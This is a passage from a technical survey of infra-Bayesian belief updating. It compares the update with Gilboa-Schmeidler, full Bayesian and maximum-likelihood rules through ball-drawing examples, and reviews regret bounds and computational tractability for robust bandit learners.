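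The infra-Bayesian update does something similar without a threshold. The first expert's pair never gives a payoff a lower value than the second's, so it has no further influence. The second expert's pair still sets the value of some payoffs, such as a bet that the economy will shrink. That bet is worth 3/11 under the second expert's pair and 7/11 under the third's, so Kate values it at 3/11, while the maximum-likelihood rule would value it at 7/11. The constant of 1/11 slightly reduces the second expert's influence, in proportion to how much worse that expert's prediction was.

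Economists are still developing maximum-likelihood updating. Suleymanov's *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (2025) uses multiple priors to explain why people often depart from Bayes' rule.

### Which parts were new

Kosoy and Appel have given two accounts of how their update relates to earlier work. In the post that first set out the mathematics of infradistributions, they named two innovations they had not found elsewhere: adding extra data to sets of distributions to get a dynamically consistent update, under which later choices match the best earlier plan, and the connection to reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that others had already studied sets of distributions and nonlinear expectations, and said they had learned of this after developing the ideas independently.

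Kosoy later wrote that the correct update rule does appear in the 1993 paper. She noted that Gilboa and Schmeidler treat beliefs only as orderings of actions, without a-measures or the function h, but called the result equivalent. Both there and on AXRP, she said the main novelty was the connection to reinforcement learning, along with consequences for decision theory and some extensions. She also doubted that the framework's learning guarantees had needed a good update rule, and thought good learning algorithms were more important in practice.

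Kosoy's later account is right about the ranking of acts, since the two rules agree whenever they use the same g. But dynamic consistency depends on g, and the g that Gilboa and Schmeidler recommended can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose an agent with the credal set C can bet on blue or red, and a green ball pays nothing. Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on blue, but if it updates on "not green" with g = 1, it switches to red. *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs* makes the same point more generally for preferences of Schmeidler's kind, and contrasts it with Brown's result that Bayes' rule is ex-ante optimal for Savage's agents.

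The agent keeps to its plan if g is the plan's own payoff outside Z, here 0. Agents with the same credal set but different plans may then rank the same bets differently after the same observation. The 1993 formula allows this choice of g, but the choice violates the consequentialism that Gilboa and Schmeidler required.

Hanany and Klibanoff gave maxmin agents a dynamically consistent update before infra-Bayesianism did. Their paper *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) describes rules that condition only some of the distributions in the set. They presented these as the first rules to reconcile typical behaviour in Ellsberg's problems with dynamic consistency after every event the agent considers possible. The innovation that Kosoy and Appel claimed in their first account is therefore best understood as a new way to obtain such an update, by adding scales and constants to the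 set. The scales had a precedent in the multipliers of Chateauneuf and Faro, and the constants in the additive constants of Maccheroni and colleagues, but both were used to describe preferences at a single time.

### What the infra-Bayesian formulation adds

The 1993 rule specifies an ordering of acts after the observation. The infra-Bayesian update also produces a set of a-measures that represents this ordering, so the agent can store its new belief and calculate with it. For an agent with the credal set C, an ordinary credal set cannot generally represent the updated ordering.

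The difference from Hanany and Klibanoff's approach appears when the available choices change. In the example where green pays nothing, suppose the agent must place its whole stake on either blue or red. Conditioning P1 alone would preserve its plan, because P1 then gives blue probability 0.75 and red 0.25. If the agent can also divide the stake, its best plan is to put 5/6 on blue and 1/6 on red, which has the same expected value, about 0.27, under P1 and P2. Conditioning P1 alone would then lead it to move the whole stake to blue, so preserving the new plan requires a different selection from C. Kovach describes this dependence on feasible and past choices as a feature of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules.

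The infra-Bayesian agent can use the same updated belief, the one for g = 0, in both problems. It chooses blue if it must place the whole stake on one colour, and puts 5/6 on blue if it can divide the stake. At that split, both corners of the updated belief give a value of 2/3. The agent only has to know what it would have received outside Z, and doesn't need to recall which other acts were available.

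An explicit belief also makes it easier to handle a series of observations. Suppose the agent with C learns that the ball is not green and also hears a witness say "blue". The witness says this with probability 0.9 if the ball is blue and 0.1 otherwise. If the agent uses the maximum-likelihood rule and learns "not green" first, it keeps only P2, and after hearing the witness it gives red a probability of 0.25. If it hears the witness first, it keeps only P1, because the report has probability 0.34 under P1 and 0.26 under P2. After learning "not green", it then gives red a probability of about 0.04. Kovach calls this a primacy effect, because an early observation can eliminate distributions that later evidence would have supported.

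An infra-Bayesian agent that uses g = 1 throughout values the bet on red at about 0.04 in either order. After "not green", it reduces P1's influence but keeps P1, so the witness's report can still support P1. The same result explains why the maximum-likelihood rule does not depend on the order of events when it agrees with Dempster's rule, which is the update with g = 1.

A learning agent also has to combine hypotheses, and the ordering of acts under each hypothesis does not contain enough information to do this. By the InfraBayes theorem, the agent must multiply each hypothesis's prior weight by its P_g(Z), which does not affect the ordering under that hypothesis. In the earlier example with equal prior weights on C and the uniform distribution U, "not green" raised the weight on C to 6/11 when g = 1. The bet on red is then worth 6/11 × 0.625 + 5/11 × 0.5, or about 0.568. If the weights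 stayed equal, the bet would be worth 0.5625, and the agent would wrongly reject it in favour of a sure 0.565. Applying the 1993 rule to the agent's overall preferences also gives the correct choice, but it does not show how much weight each hypothesis now has.

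## Updating every probability in the set, and the conflict with earlier plans

Full Bayesian updating conditions every distribution in the agent's credal set on the observation and keeps all the results. Unlike the infra-Bayesian update and Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 rules, it does not require the utility of an act outside the observed event. Gong and Meng (2017) say in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that people who work with lower and upper probabilities use this rule more than any other. It reduces to Bayes' rule when the set has one member. With a larger set, an agent that chooses by the worst case may abandon the plan it made before the observation.

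### Lower previsions and the generalised Bayes rule

Peter Walley based his theory of imprecise probability on the prices at which a person would trade. As de Cooman and Zaffalon describe it in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, the lower prevision of a payoff f is the highest number such that the person would buy f at any price below it. The upper prevision is the lowest number such that the person would sell f at any price above it. Bayesian theory requires the two to be equal, which gives every payoff a fair price, but Walley lets the upper prevision exceed the lower. With the credal set C from the ball example, a person would buy the bet on blue for less than 0.2, sell it for more than 0.3, and have no preference at prices in between.

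Walley calls lower previsions coherent if the price of a payoff is at least its worst outcome, the price of a sum is at least the sum of the prices, and multiplying a payoff by a non-negative number multiplies its price by that number. Coherent lower previsions are exactly the lower expectations of closed, convex sets of distributions, so Walley's theory and the theory of credal sets describe the same beliefs.

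Walley's generalised Bayes rule sets the price of f after an event Z. Suppose the person agrees to buy f at a price v, on the understanding that the deal is off if Z does not happen. The deal pays f − v in Z and 0 elsewhere. The updated lower prevision is the price v at which this deal is only just acceptable:

h(f − v in Z, 0 elsewhere) = 0.

For the bet on blue and "not green", the deal has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.4v under P1 and 0.2 − 0.8v under P2. The smaller of these is zero when v = 0.25.

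In general, the expected value of the deal under a distribution p is p(Z) × (E_p(f | Z) − v). If every member of the set gives Z a positive probability, the smallest of these products is zero exactly when v is the smallest conditional expectation in the set. In that case, the generalised Bayes rule gives the same values as full Bayesian updating. If the set has only one member, the solution is E_p(f | Z), as in Bayes' rule.

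The rule can fail to determine a unique price when the lowest probability of Z is zero. This happens with the earlier set of all mixtures of P2 and a distribution that makes green certain. The second distribution gives the deal a value of 0 at any price, so every v up to 0.25 solves the equation. Conditioning only the distributions that give Z positive probability yields the largest solution, 0.25. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) shows that under weaker coherence conditions, the solution may not be unique even when the event has a positive lower probability.

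Pires derived the same rule from preferences. She assumes that the agent follows maxmin expected utility before and after the observation, with the same utility function, and adds an axiom about sure payoffs. Under this axiom, the agent is indifferent between f and a sure payoff v after learning Z exactly when, beforehand, it was indifferent between v and f★v, which pays f in Z and v elsewhere. Subtracting v from both sides turns this condition into Walley's equation. For example, a payoff of 1 on blue, 0 on red and 0.25 on green has a lower expectation of 0.25 under C.

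Full Bayesian updating completes each act with that act's own updated value, whereas the infra-Bayesian update completes every act with the same g. Under Pires's axiom, two acts with different updated values therefore have different completions, so their ranking after the observation can differ from their ranking before it.

One advantage of full Bayesian updating is that the order of observations never matters, because conditioning a single distribution gives the same result in any order. The rule also preserves unanimous preferences. If one act is better than another under every distribution in the set, and the two are the same outside Z, the first act is still better under every distribution after conditioning on Z. Kovach reports a 2008 result by Ghirardato and co-authors that full Bayesian updating is equivalent to dynamic consistency for these unanimous preferences.

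### Dilation and the failure to learn

Conditioning can make a credal set less informative. Gong and Meng give the example of a trial in which a fair draw decides which of two patients, Oreta and Tang, gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. By symmetry, the probability before the draw that Oreta improves more than Tang is ½. Let θ be the probability that she does if Tang gets treatment I. The probability if Tang gets treatment II is then 1 − θ, because the two must average ½. Nobody knows which treatment is better, so θ can be anything from 0 to 1. After the draw, whatever its result, the probability that Oreta improves more can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

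Statisticians call it dilation when an event's range of probabilities becomes wider, and contains the old range, whatever the result of the observation. This cannot happen with a single distribution, because the probability before the observation is an average of the probabilities after it. C does not meet this definition, because learning "green" makes blue impossible, but learning "not green" widens the range for blue from 0.2–0.3 to 0.25–0.75.

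Dilation causes a problem for a worst-case agent. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 1 if Oreta improves more. The bet is worth ½ before the draw and 0 after it, whatever the result, so the agent knows in advance that it will sell the bet for any positive sum after the draw. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, propose a condition that rules this out, "not all news can be bad news": if a payoff is worth at most c after every possible observation, it must be worth at most c beforehand.

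An infra-Bayesian agent with the same credal set keeps the bet. Suppose it can sell the bet for 0.4 once it knows the draw. Always keeping the bet is worth 0.5 and always selling it is worth 0.4, so the agent plans to keep it. If Tang gets treatment I, the agent updates with g equal to what the bet would have paid under the other draw. Before normalisation, keeping the bet is worth 0.5 and selling it is worth 0.2. The worst case for selling is θ = 1, where the agent gives up a certain win and would have lost under the other draw.

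Some statisticians accept wide probability ranges as the proper result of ignorance. De Cooman and Zaffalon consider a patient with a 99% chance of being healthy and a test that would settle the diagnosis. The result is missing, and the doctor doesn't know why. The patient is certainly healthy if results go missing only for healthy patients, and certainly ill if they go missing only for ill patients, so the probability of illness can be anything from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon think the doctor should accept this and look for more information.

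Updating is harder when the agent starts with no information. Hill (2022) names complete ignorance as one of two situations that make non-Bayesian beliefs hard to update, the other being a surprising event. Suppose the ball is red or blue, and the credal set contains every distribution over the two colours. The witness, who is right with probability 0.9, says "red". Conditioning does not change the distributions that make red or blue certain, so the probability of red still ranges from 0 to 1, however many such witnesses there are.

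Gong and Meng prove that full Bayesian updating and the Geometric rule both have this limitation in general. The Geometric rule divides low(A) by low(Z), as the infra-Bayesian update does when g = 0. In the example, the update with g = 0 gives a bet on either colour a value of 0. With g = 1, the bet on red is worth 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the bet on blue is worth 0. Whether an infra-Bayesian agent can learn when it starts from complete ignorance therefore depends on g.

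### A plan that full Bayesian updating reverses

Using C again, we can suppose that a green ball pays nothing. If the ball is not green, the agent may either bet 1 on blue or take a sure 0.4.

| | Bet on blue | Sure 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan's expected value under P1 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Plan's expected value under P2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Worst case before the draw | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Worst case after full Bayesian updating | 0.25 | 0.4 |
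| Value after the infra-Bayesian update with g = 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Before the draw, the agent plans to bet if it learns "not green". After it learns this and conditions every member of C, it takes the sure 0.4 instead, even though the plan already accounted for this observation.

The agent switches because the worst case for the sure payoff changes. Before the draw, that payoff does worst under P1, where the agent collects the 0.4 only 40% of the time. Conditioning on "not green" removes this risk, so the sure payoff is worth 0.4 under every distribution. The bet on blue does worst under P2 both before and after conditioning. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the difference between the observation's probability under P1 and its probability under P2, so the sure payoff still does worst under P1.

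The reversal also depends on the worst-case rule. Compared with the plan to take 0.4, the plan to bet is better by 0.14 under P1 and worse by 0.12 under P2. A person who follows Walley prefers one option only when it is better under every probability in the set, so they have no preference between these plans. After conditioning, the bet's expected value ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, which includes 0.4, so they still have no preference and no reversal occurs.

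An agent that updates every distribution in its set can depart from its earlier plan even when they all give the observation the same probability. Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns ½ on tails whatever it says, and on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is always to say "tails", which is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Saying what the coin shows is worth 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

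If the coin lands heads, conditioning favours neither environment, because both gave heads a probability of ½. Each answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that only conditions is indifferent between them. The infra-Bayesian agent also adds what it would have earned on tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. In the worst case, saying "heads" is then worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5, so the agent says "tails", as planned. The constants in the a-measures preserve the plan here, while the scales preserve it in the ball example with g = 0.

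### Why the infra-Bayesian update keeps the plan

Suppose that the best available plan yields f* in Z and g outside it, and that the agent could have chosen any other available act f in Z without changing g. Since the plan is best, h(f*★g) ≥ h(f★g). Subtracting h(0★g) from both sides and dividing by P_g(Z) gives

(h|Z,g)(f*) ≥ (h|Z,g)(f).

This property, dynamic consistency, holds for any infradistribution, crisp or not, as long as P_g(Z) is positive. The proof does not use the concavity of h, so the property comes from how the update completes acts and does not depend on caution.

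As before, g must equal the plan's own utility outside Z. Updating with g = 1, which made the agent switch from blue to red, would also make it take the sure 0.4 here.

### The price is consequentialism

Suppose a green ball pays c instead of nothing. The plan to bet on blue still does worst under P2, where it is worth 0.2 + 0.2c. As long as c is at most 0.4, the plan to take the sure payoff does worst under P1, where it is worth 0.16 + 0.6c. The second value is higher when c is above 0.1. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same credal set can therefore learn the same thing and face the same two options, but choose differently. If a green ball would have paid the first agent nothing and the second 0.2, the first bets on blue and the second takes the sure 0.4. This violates consequentialism, because neither agent can still receive the payoff for green.

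In the coin example, the agent's best choice when the coin lands heads depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. Suppose it would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails, earning nothing in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. When the coin lands heads, saying "heads" is now worth 0.25 in the worst case and saying "tails" is worth 0, so the agent should say "heads".

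No update of C after "not green" can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Before the draw, the agent prefers blue to red if green pays 0, and red to blue if green pays 1. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep each preference after learning that the ball is not green. Consequentialism requires it to rank blue and red the same way whatever green would have paid. More generally, an agent that satisfies both requirements after every event must obey Savage's sure-thing principle before it observes anything.

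For an expected-utility agent, conditioning does not conflict with earlier plans. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) cites Ghirardato's 2002 result that conditioning is the only dynamically consistent update for such an agent. *Inertial Updating* (2023) proves a similar result within its own model. An agent that satisfies expected utility, consequentialism and a further coherence condition is dynamically consistent exactly when it conditions on every event to which it gave positive probability. The paper also notes that dynamic consistency does not restrict beliefs after an event of probability zero.

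Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton reached a related conclusion in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (1993) without assuming expected utility. They assume that preferences are "based on beliefs", meaning that the event an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. They also assume that preferences keep this property after updating, that updates are dynamically consistent, and that some technical conditions like Savage's hold. Under these assumptions, a single probability distribution must represent the agent's beliefs, but the agent may still rank lotteries by something other than expected utility.

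A maxmin agent meets the first assumption before it observes anything, because it always prefers to bet on the event whose lowest probability is higher. After an infra-Bayesian update, it can fail the second. Suppose the agent with C would have received 0.2 if the ball had been green. After "not green", it prefers to bet on blue if the prize is 1, because the completed bets are worth 0.24 for blue and 0.22 for red. If the prize is 0.1, it prefers red, because the completed bets are worth 0.06 for blue and 0.10 for red. The theorem therefore does not apply to this agent.

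### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a maxmin agent can satisfy both requirements if what it may learn is fixed in advance and its credal set is rectangular with respect to that information. Suppose the agent will learn only whether the ball is green. Its set is rectangular if combining the probability of "not green" from any member with the conditional probabilities of red and blue given "not green" from any other always produces a distribution in the set.

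C is not rectangular, because its members link the two. Those that make "not green" likely also make red likely once green is ruled out. The smallest rectangular set that contains C, which we can call R, has four corners:

| Probability of "not green" from | Red and blue, given "not green", from | Red, blue, green |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | P1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| P1 | P2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| P2 | P1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
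| P2 | P2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

To see why rectangularity removes the conflict, let v(f) be the lowest conditional expectation of f in Z, and let w be the lowest conditional expectation of g outside Z. On a rectangular set, the worst case can combine the two freely with any probability q that the set gives to Z, so

h(f★g) = the minimum over q of q v(f) + (1 − q)w.

If every q is above zero, this quantity rises whenever v(f) rises. Therefore, for any g, the infra-Bayesian update ranks acts by v(f), as full Bayesian updating does.

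With g = 0, the values are equal too. The formula becomes low(Z) × v(f), and dividing by the denominator, low(Z), leaves v(f). For R, both updates value the bet on blue at 0.25 and the sure payoff at 0.4. With g = ½, the infra-Bayesian values are about 0.33 and 0.53, so the sure payoff still ranks higher.

The agent with R makes a different plan from the start, to take the sure 0.4, and never reverses it. Before the draw, the bet on blue is worth only 0.1, under the corner (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), while the sure payoff is worth 0.16. But C put the probability of blue between 0.2 and 0.3, and R allows anything from 0.1 to 0.6, so replacing C with R makes the agent consistent by discarding information it had.

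Whether a set is rectangular also depends on which question the observation will answer. If every colour has a positive lower probability, a set that is rectangular both for "green or not" and for "red or not" can have only one member. Gul and Pesendorfer object that restricting the possible observations makes the theory unusable where people choose or affect what they learn. Reinforcement learning is one such case, because an agent's actions help determine its observations. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning nevertheless often assume rectangularity, because it lets them solve a problem by working backwards one step at a time.

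*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) examines when statisticians may condition every member of a set and then choose by the worst case. They often use this method because it is easier to compute than the worst-case plan, and some defend it as more conservative. The paper argues that this defence works only if the set meets the requirement that gives the paper its title. Otherwise, the method implicitly brings in beliefs from outside the original set. In the ball example, an agent with C that foresees its updated value of 0.25 for the bet on blue, and multiplies it by the lowest probability of "not green", gets 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. This is the bet's expected value under (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which is in R but not in C.

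### Conditioning only part of the set

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules condition only the members of the set that support the earlier plan. In the choice between the bet on blue and the sure 0.4, these are the members that give blue a conditional probability of at least 0.4. Within C, they are the mixtures with a weight of at least 6/13 on P1. The agent has to drop P2, even though it gave the observation the highest probability of any member. Whether a distribution stays depends on the earlier plan, so this approach also violates consequentialism.

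In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) study a related idea for statisticians who choose by the worst case over an unknown parameter, which in the ball example is whether P1 or P2 is correct. Each decision problem has a least favourable prior, the prior over the parameter that makes the best achievable result as bad as possible. Lim and Park prove that if a criterion for choosing after seeing the data is dynamically consistent with the worst-case plan, it must agree with updating this one prior by Bayes' rule.

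Suppose the agent in the ball example can divide its stake between the bet on blue and the sure 0.4. The best plan puts 8/13 on the bet and is worth about 0.246 under both P1 and P2. The least favourable prior gives P1 a weight of 6/13. Conditioned on "not green", this prior gives blue a probability of exactly 0.4, so the agent is indifferent between all divisions of its stake and has no reason to leave its plan. The infra-Bayesian update with g = 0 gives the agent a reason to prefer the plan, because it ranks the 8/13 split strictly above all others.

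The least favourable prior also changes with the problem. For example, if the sure payoff were 0.6, the weight on P1 would be 14/17. A Bayesian's prior describes their beliefs and stays the same in every problem, and Lim and Park note that the Bayesian is dynamically consistent in all of them. An infradistribution is like a Bayesian prior in this respect.

Gul and Pesendorfer's own rule satisfies consequentialism, and their agent never wants to commit in advance but does care about the order in which it learns things. The rule applies to beliefs that one can write as a weighted mixture of statements such as "the ball is red or green". The set D, the enlarged version of C, is such a belief, with weights of 0.1 on red, 0.2 on blue, 0.2 on green, 0.1 on "red or blue" and 0.4 on "red or green".

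When the agent learns "not green", it splits the 0.4 on "red or green" equally between the two colors and discards green's share. This leaves 0.3 on red, 0.2 on blue and 0.1 on "red or blue". Dividing by the total of 0.6 gives lowest probabilities of 0.5 for red and 1/3 for blue, whereas full Bayesian updating of D would give 0.25 for both. Under the new rule, the possible observations can't all lower the agent's valuation of a payoff, but they can all raise it. For example, an agent may value a payoff at ½ after every possible observation but at less than ½ if it learns everything at once.

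### Is it rational to change the plan?

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein turned these difficulties into a general criticism in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They argue that theories which treat Ellsberg's choices as rational lead to absurd behaviour over time. An agent may change its plan for no good reason. If it anticipates this, it may refuse free information. If it avoids both problems by letting past alternatives affect its choices, it behaves like someone who cannot ignore sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer to see Ellsberg's choices as mistakes, in which people apply a habit that protects them against opponents who control the odds.

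The ball example contains all three kinds of behaviour. The agent that uses full Bayesian updating plans to bet on blue but then takes the 0.4 instead. If it foresees this switch, it values its prospects at 0.16 instead of 0.2, and would give up as much as 0.04 to choose before learning whether the ball is green. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps its plan and has no reason to avoid the information, but its choice depends on what it would have received if the ball had been green.

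Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that these results reflect trade-offs that are unavoidable under ambiguity. In his view, an agent that refuses free information still values information in itself, but it values the ability to commit more. It refuses because the information would lead it to a choice that its earlier self does not want. In the ball example, an agent that could commit to betting on blue would lose nothing by learning the colour. Siniscalchi later developed a theory of such agents. As Gul and Pesendorfer describe it, the agent conditions every probability in its set, predicts what it will choose at each later stage, and treats those choices as constraints on its present plan.

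Kovach defends some changes of plan as reasonable. He adds a third distribution, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), to P1 and P2. His agent at first prefers one bet to another because of P1, under which the ball is probably green. When the agent learns that the ball is not green, it has reason to doubt P1, and Kovach thinks it may sensibly switch. An infra-Bayesian would reply that the plan already allowed for this evidence, because the worst case before the draw weighted each distribution's payoffs in Z by the probability it gave to Z. The two sides disagree about whether the agent should guard against P1 over the whole problem or only over the part it now faces.

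Experiments with people tend to favour consequentialism. Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort ran a version of Ellsberg's urn in which subjects received information between choices, and reported in 2012 that the subjects obeyed consequentialism more often than dynamic consistency. This counts against the infra-Bayesian update as a description of human choice, but Kosoy and Appel's aim is an agent with performance guarantees. The usual guarantees for learning algorithms, such as regret bounds, apply to the whole policy as evaluated under the prior, so an agent that departs from its best plan can lose them. For the agent with C, switching to the sure 0.4 lowers the guaranteed expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.16.

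## Results that do not follow from the special cases

The reductions to Bayes' rule and maxmin expected utility describe how an agent values acts once it has a belief. Kosoy and Appel also wanted an agent that could learn which of its partial hypotheses was true and then do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. No reduction can establish this, because a hypothesis with a single distribution is no longer partial. Learning guarantees of this kind need separate proofs, and Kosoy and her co-authors have published several since 2024.

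### Regret against a worst-case value

Most of these proofs concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes the outcome. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed expected reward. The learner's regret after T rounds is T times the best arm's expected reward, minus the learner's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

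*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a credal set instead. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x, and the learner knows a class of hypotheses that contains the true one, h\*. In each round the learner picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution from h\*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that happened earlier. The worst-case value of arm x is the lowest expected reward over the distributions in h\*(x).

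Let V\* be the largest of these values. Regret is then

R_T = T V\* − (expected total reward).

When every credal set has one member, this is the ordinary definition. Otherwise the target is lower than the best arm's actual performance, because the learner does not have to exploit favorable outcomes that no true hypothesis guarantees.

Suppose that in every round of the ball example the learner bets on red or blue, and that its only hypothesis is the credal set C. The bet on blue gives V\* = 0.2. If every draw follows P2, a learner that always bets on blue earns 0.2 a round and has no regret, although red would have earned 0.6. Now suppose the learner also has the hypothesis that every draw follows P2. This hypothesis is also true, and its worst-case value is 0.6, so a learner with low regret against every true hypothesis must soon switch to red. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds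 for Robust Online Decision Making*, make the general point that such a learner earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

### Learning which credal set is true

Kosoy illustrates her setting with a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected total number of leisure trips is fixed, but residents switch between beach and cinema unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. A hypothesis specifies this expected total and the expected traffic on the crossing road. Its credal set contains every distribution with those expectations. The reward is higher when drivers spend less time at red lights.

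The theory of stochastic bandits does not cover this problem, because the split between beach and cinema follows no fixed distribution. The usual theory of adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms does not cover it either. That theory requires the reward in each round to depend on the arm in some regular way, but drivers might change their habits abruptly when a red light passes a certain length.

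Her theorem rests on four assumptions:

- A credal set restricts only the mean outcome, and contains every distribution whose mean lies in a certain region.
- Linear equations define that region, with no inequalities beyond the limits of the outcome space itself.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome, and small changes in the outcome change it only slightly.
- Finitely many parameters identify each hypothesis, and the equations are linear in those parameters.

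The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest worst-case value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially. It then drops the hypotheses that fit this average badly. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. If the chosen hypothesis fits the average outcome, the learner has earned at least what that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least V\* as long as the true hypothesis is still in the set.

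With N rounds, the expected regret is at most of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. The bound improves to order log N if there is a "gap", meaning that any hypothesis that would lead the learner to choose a worse arm predicts mean outcomes for that arm that differ from the true ones by at least a fixed distance. Kosoy applies the second bound to repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. For games that meet the gap condition, the more general theory therefore improves on the order √N bound that an earlier, similar algorithm had for this older problem.

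The coefficient of √N includes 1/S, where S measures how far the equations are from being tangent to the outcome space. Suppose outcomes lie in a disc of radius 1, a hypothesis confines the mean to a horizontal line, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. For a line at height 0.6, S is 0.8, and misjudging the height by 0.005 changes the worst-case reward by about 0.004. For a line at height 0.99, S is about 0.14, and the same error changes it by about 0.04.

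Kosoy proves that some dependence on S is unavoidable. In her example, the equations come closer to tangency as the number of rounds N grows, and regret is at least of order N^((n−3)/(n−1)), where n is the dimension of the space containing the arms. For n = 11 the exponent is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as n increases. In the limit the hypotheses amount to inequalities, so she concludes that the theorem's restriction to equations would be hard to remove. This obstacle does not arise in stochastic linear bandits, where an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its coordinates, because each hypothesis gives an arm one possible mean and S is always 1.

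### A criterion for learnability

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and ask which classes of credal-set hypotheses are learnable, meaning that some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times T^p for some p less than 1. Their criterion adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced for hypotheses with single distributions. Some hypotheses nearly agree with the learner's current predictions about the actions it is likely to take. The learner will not soon be able to tell these hypotheses apart, so it should choose actions that do well whichever is true. The coefficient measures the smallest shortfall the learner can ensure.

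With credal sets, agreement is asymmetric. A prediction agrees with a hypothesis if it is close to some distribution in that hypothesis's set, so a hypothesis with a large set agrees with more predictions. Appel and Kosoy also count each hypothesis by degree rather than using a sharp cutoff. The class is learnable if their coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the tolerance for disagreement and the learner has a good enough prediction method. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power. The upper and lower bounds on the rate differ. They are about T^(3/4) and T^(1/2), respectively, for a coefficient that shrinks as the square root of the tolerance, ignoring prediction errors.

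For finitely many hypotheses, the algorithm makes predictions by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the market's odds stray from its credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, so the odds cannot stray for long from a true hypothesis. Another bettor profits when the odds overestimate the reward. Appel and Kosoy use an arm whose reward is always 0.8 to show why this bettor is necessary. The hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7 is true, and a prediction of 0.9 is fully consistent with it but overestimates the reward. When each hypothesis is a single distribution, accurate predictions rule out persistent overestimates.

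For linear problems, their method gives a regret bound proportional to the number of parameters, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to the square of that number. In the special case of stochastic linear bandits, the earlier bound was worse than the classical one, but the new bound has the same dependence on dimension as the classical one.

The method also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a credal set over the next state and reward. Regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, where S is now the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After adjusting for the two results' different reward scales, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for 10 states and 4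 actions. Appel and Kosoy do not provide an efficient algorithm.

### When the learner can do the computation

A framework for agents with limited computing power needs learners that such agents can run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first such learner for a class of robust bandit problems. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T and the size of the problem's description, and its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The result holds when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the arm x to the mean outcome y. The equations must also stay a fixed distance from tangency.

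Under the true hypothesis, the possible vectors (1, x, y) lie in an unknown linear subspace. The learner approximates the part it has seen with an ellipsoid. It scores each arm by minimising, over possible outcomes, the reward plus a penalty for lying far out relative to the ellipsoid. It plays the arm with the best score until the average outcome has accumulated a large enough penalty, then stretches the ellipsoid towards that average. The ellipsoid is stretched about log T times. Each period between stretches adds at most about √T to the regret, plus about 1/√T per round, which gives the total of √T up to logarithmic factors. The learner may never discover the whole subspace, but it loses nothing from directions that the adversary never uses.

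Finding the best arm means maximising a minimum, which is often hard. Here convex duality turns the minimum into a maximum, and a known algorithm for problems with a fixed number of quadratic constraints solves the resulting problem to any required accuracy.

Several small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, which naturally describes distributions over a finite list of outcomes such as the three colours. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope, and a third is to allow constraints that multiply the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis together. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

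According to the paper, its authors proved a weaker bound of order T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T from their notes. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs, which the authors revised over several rounds.

### A lower bound from a special case

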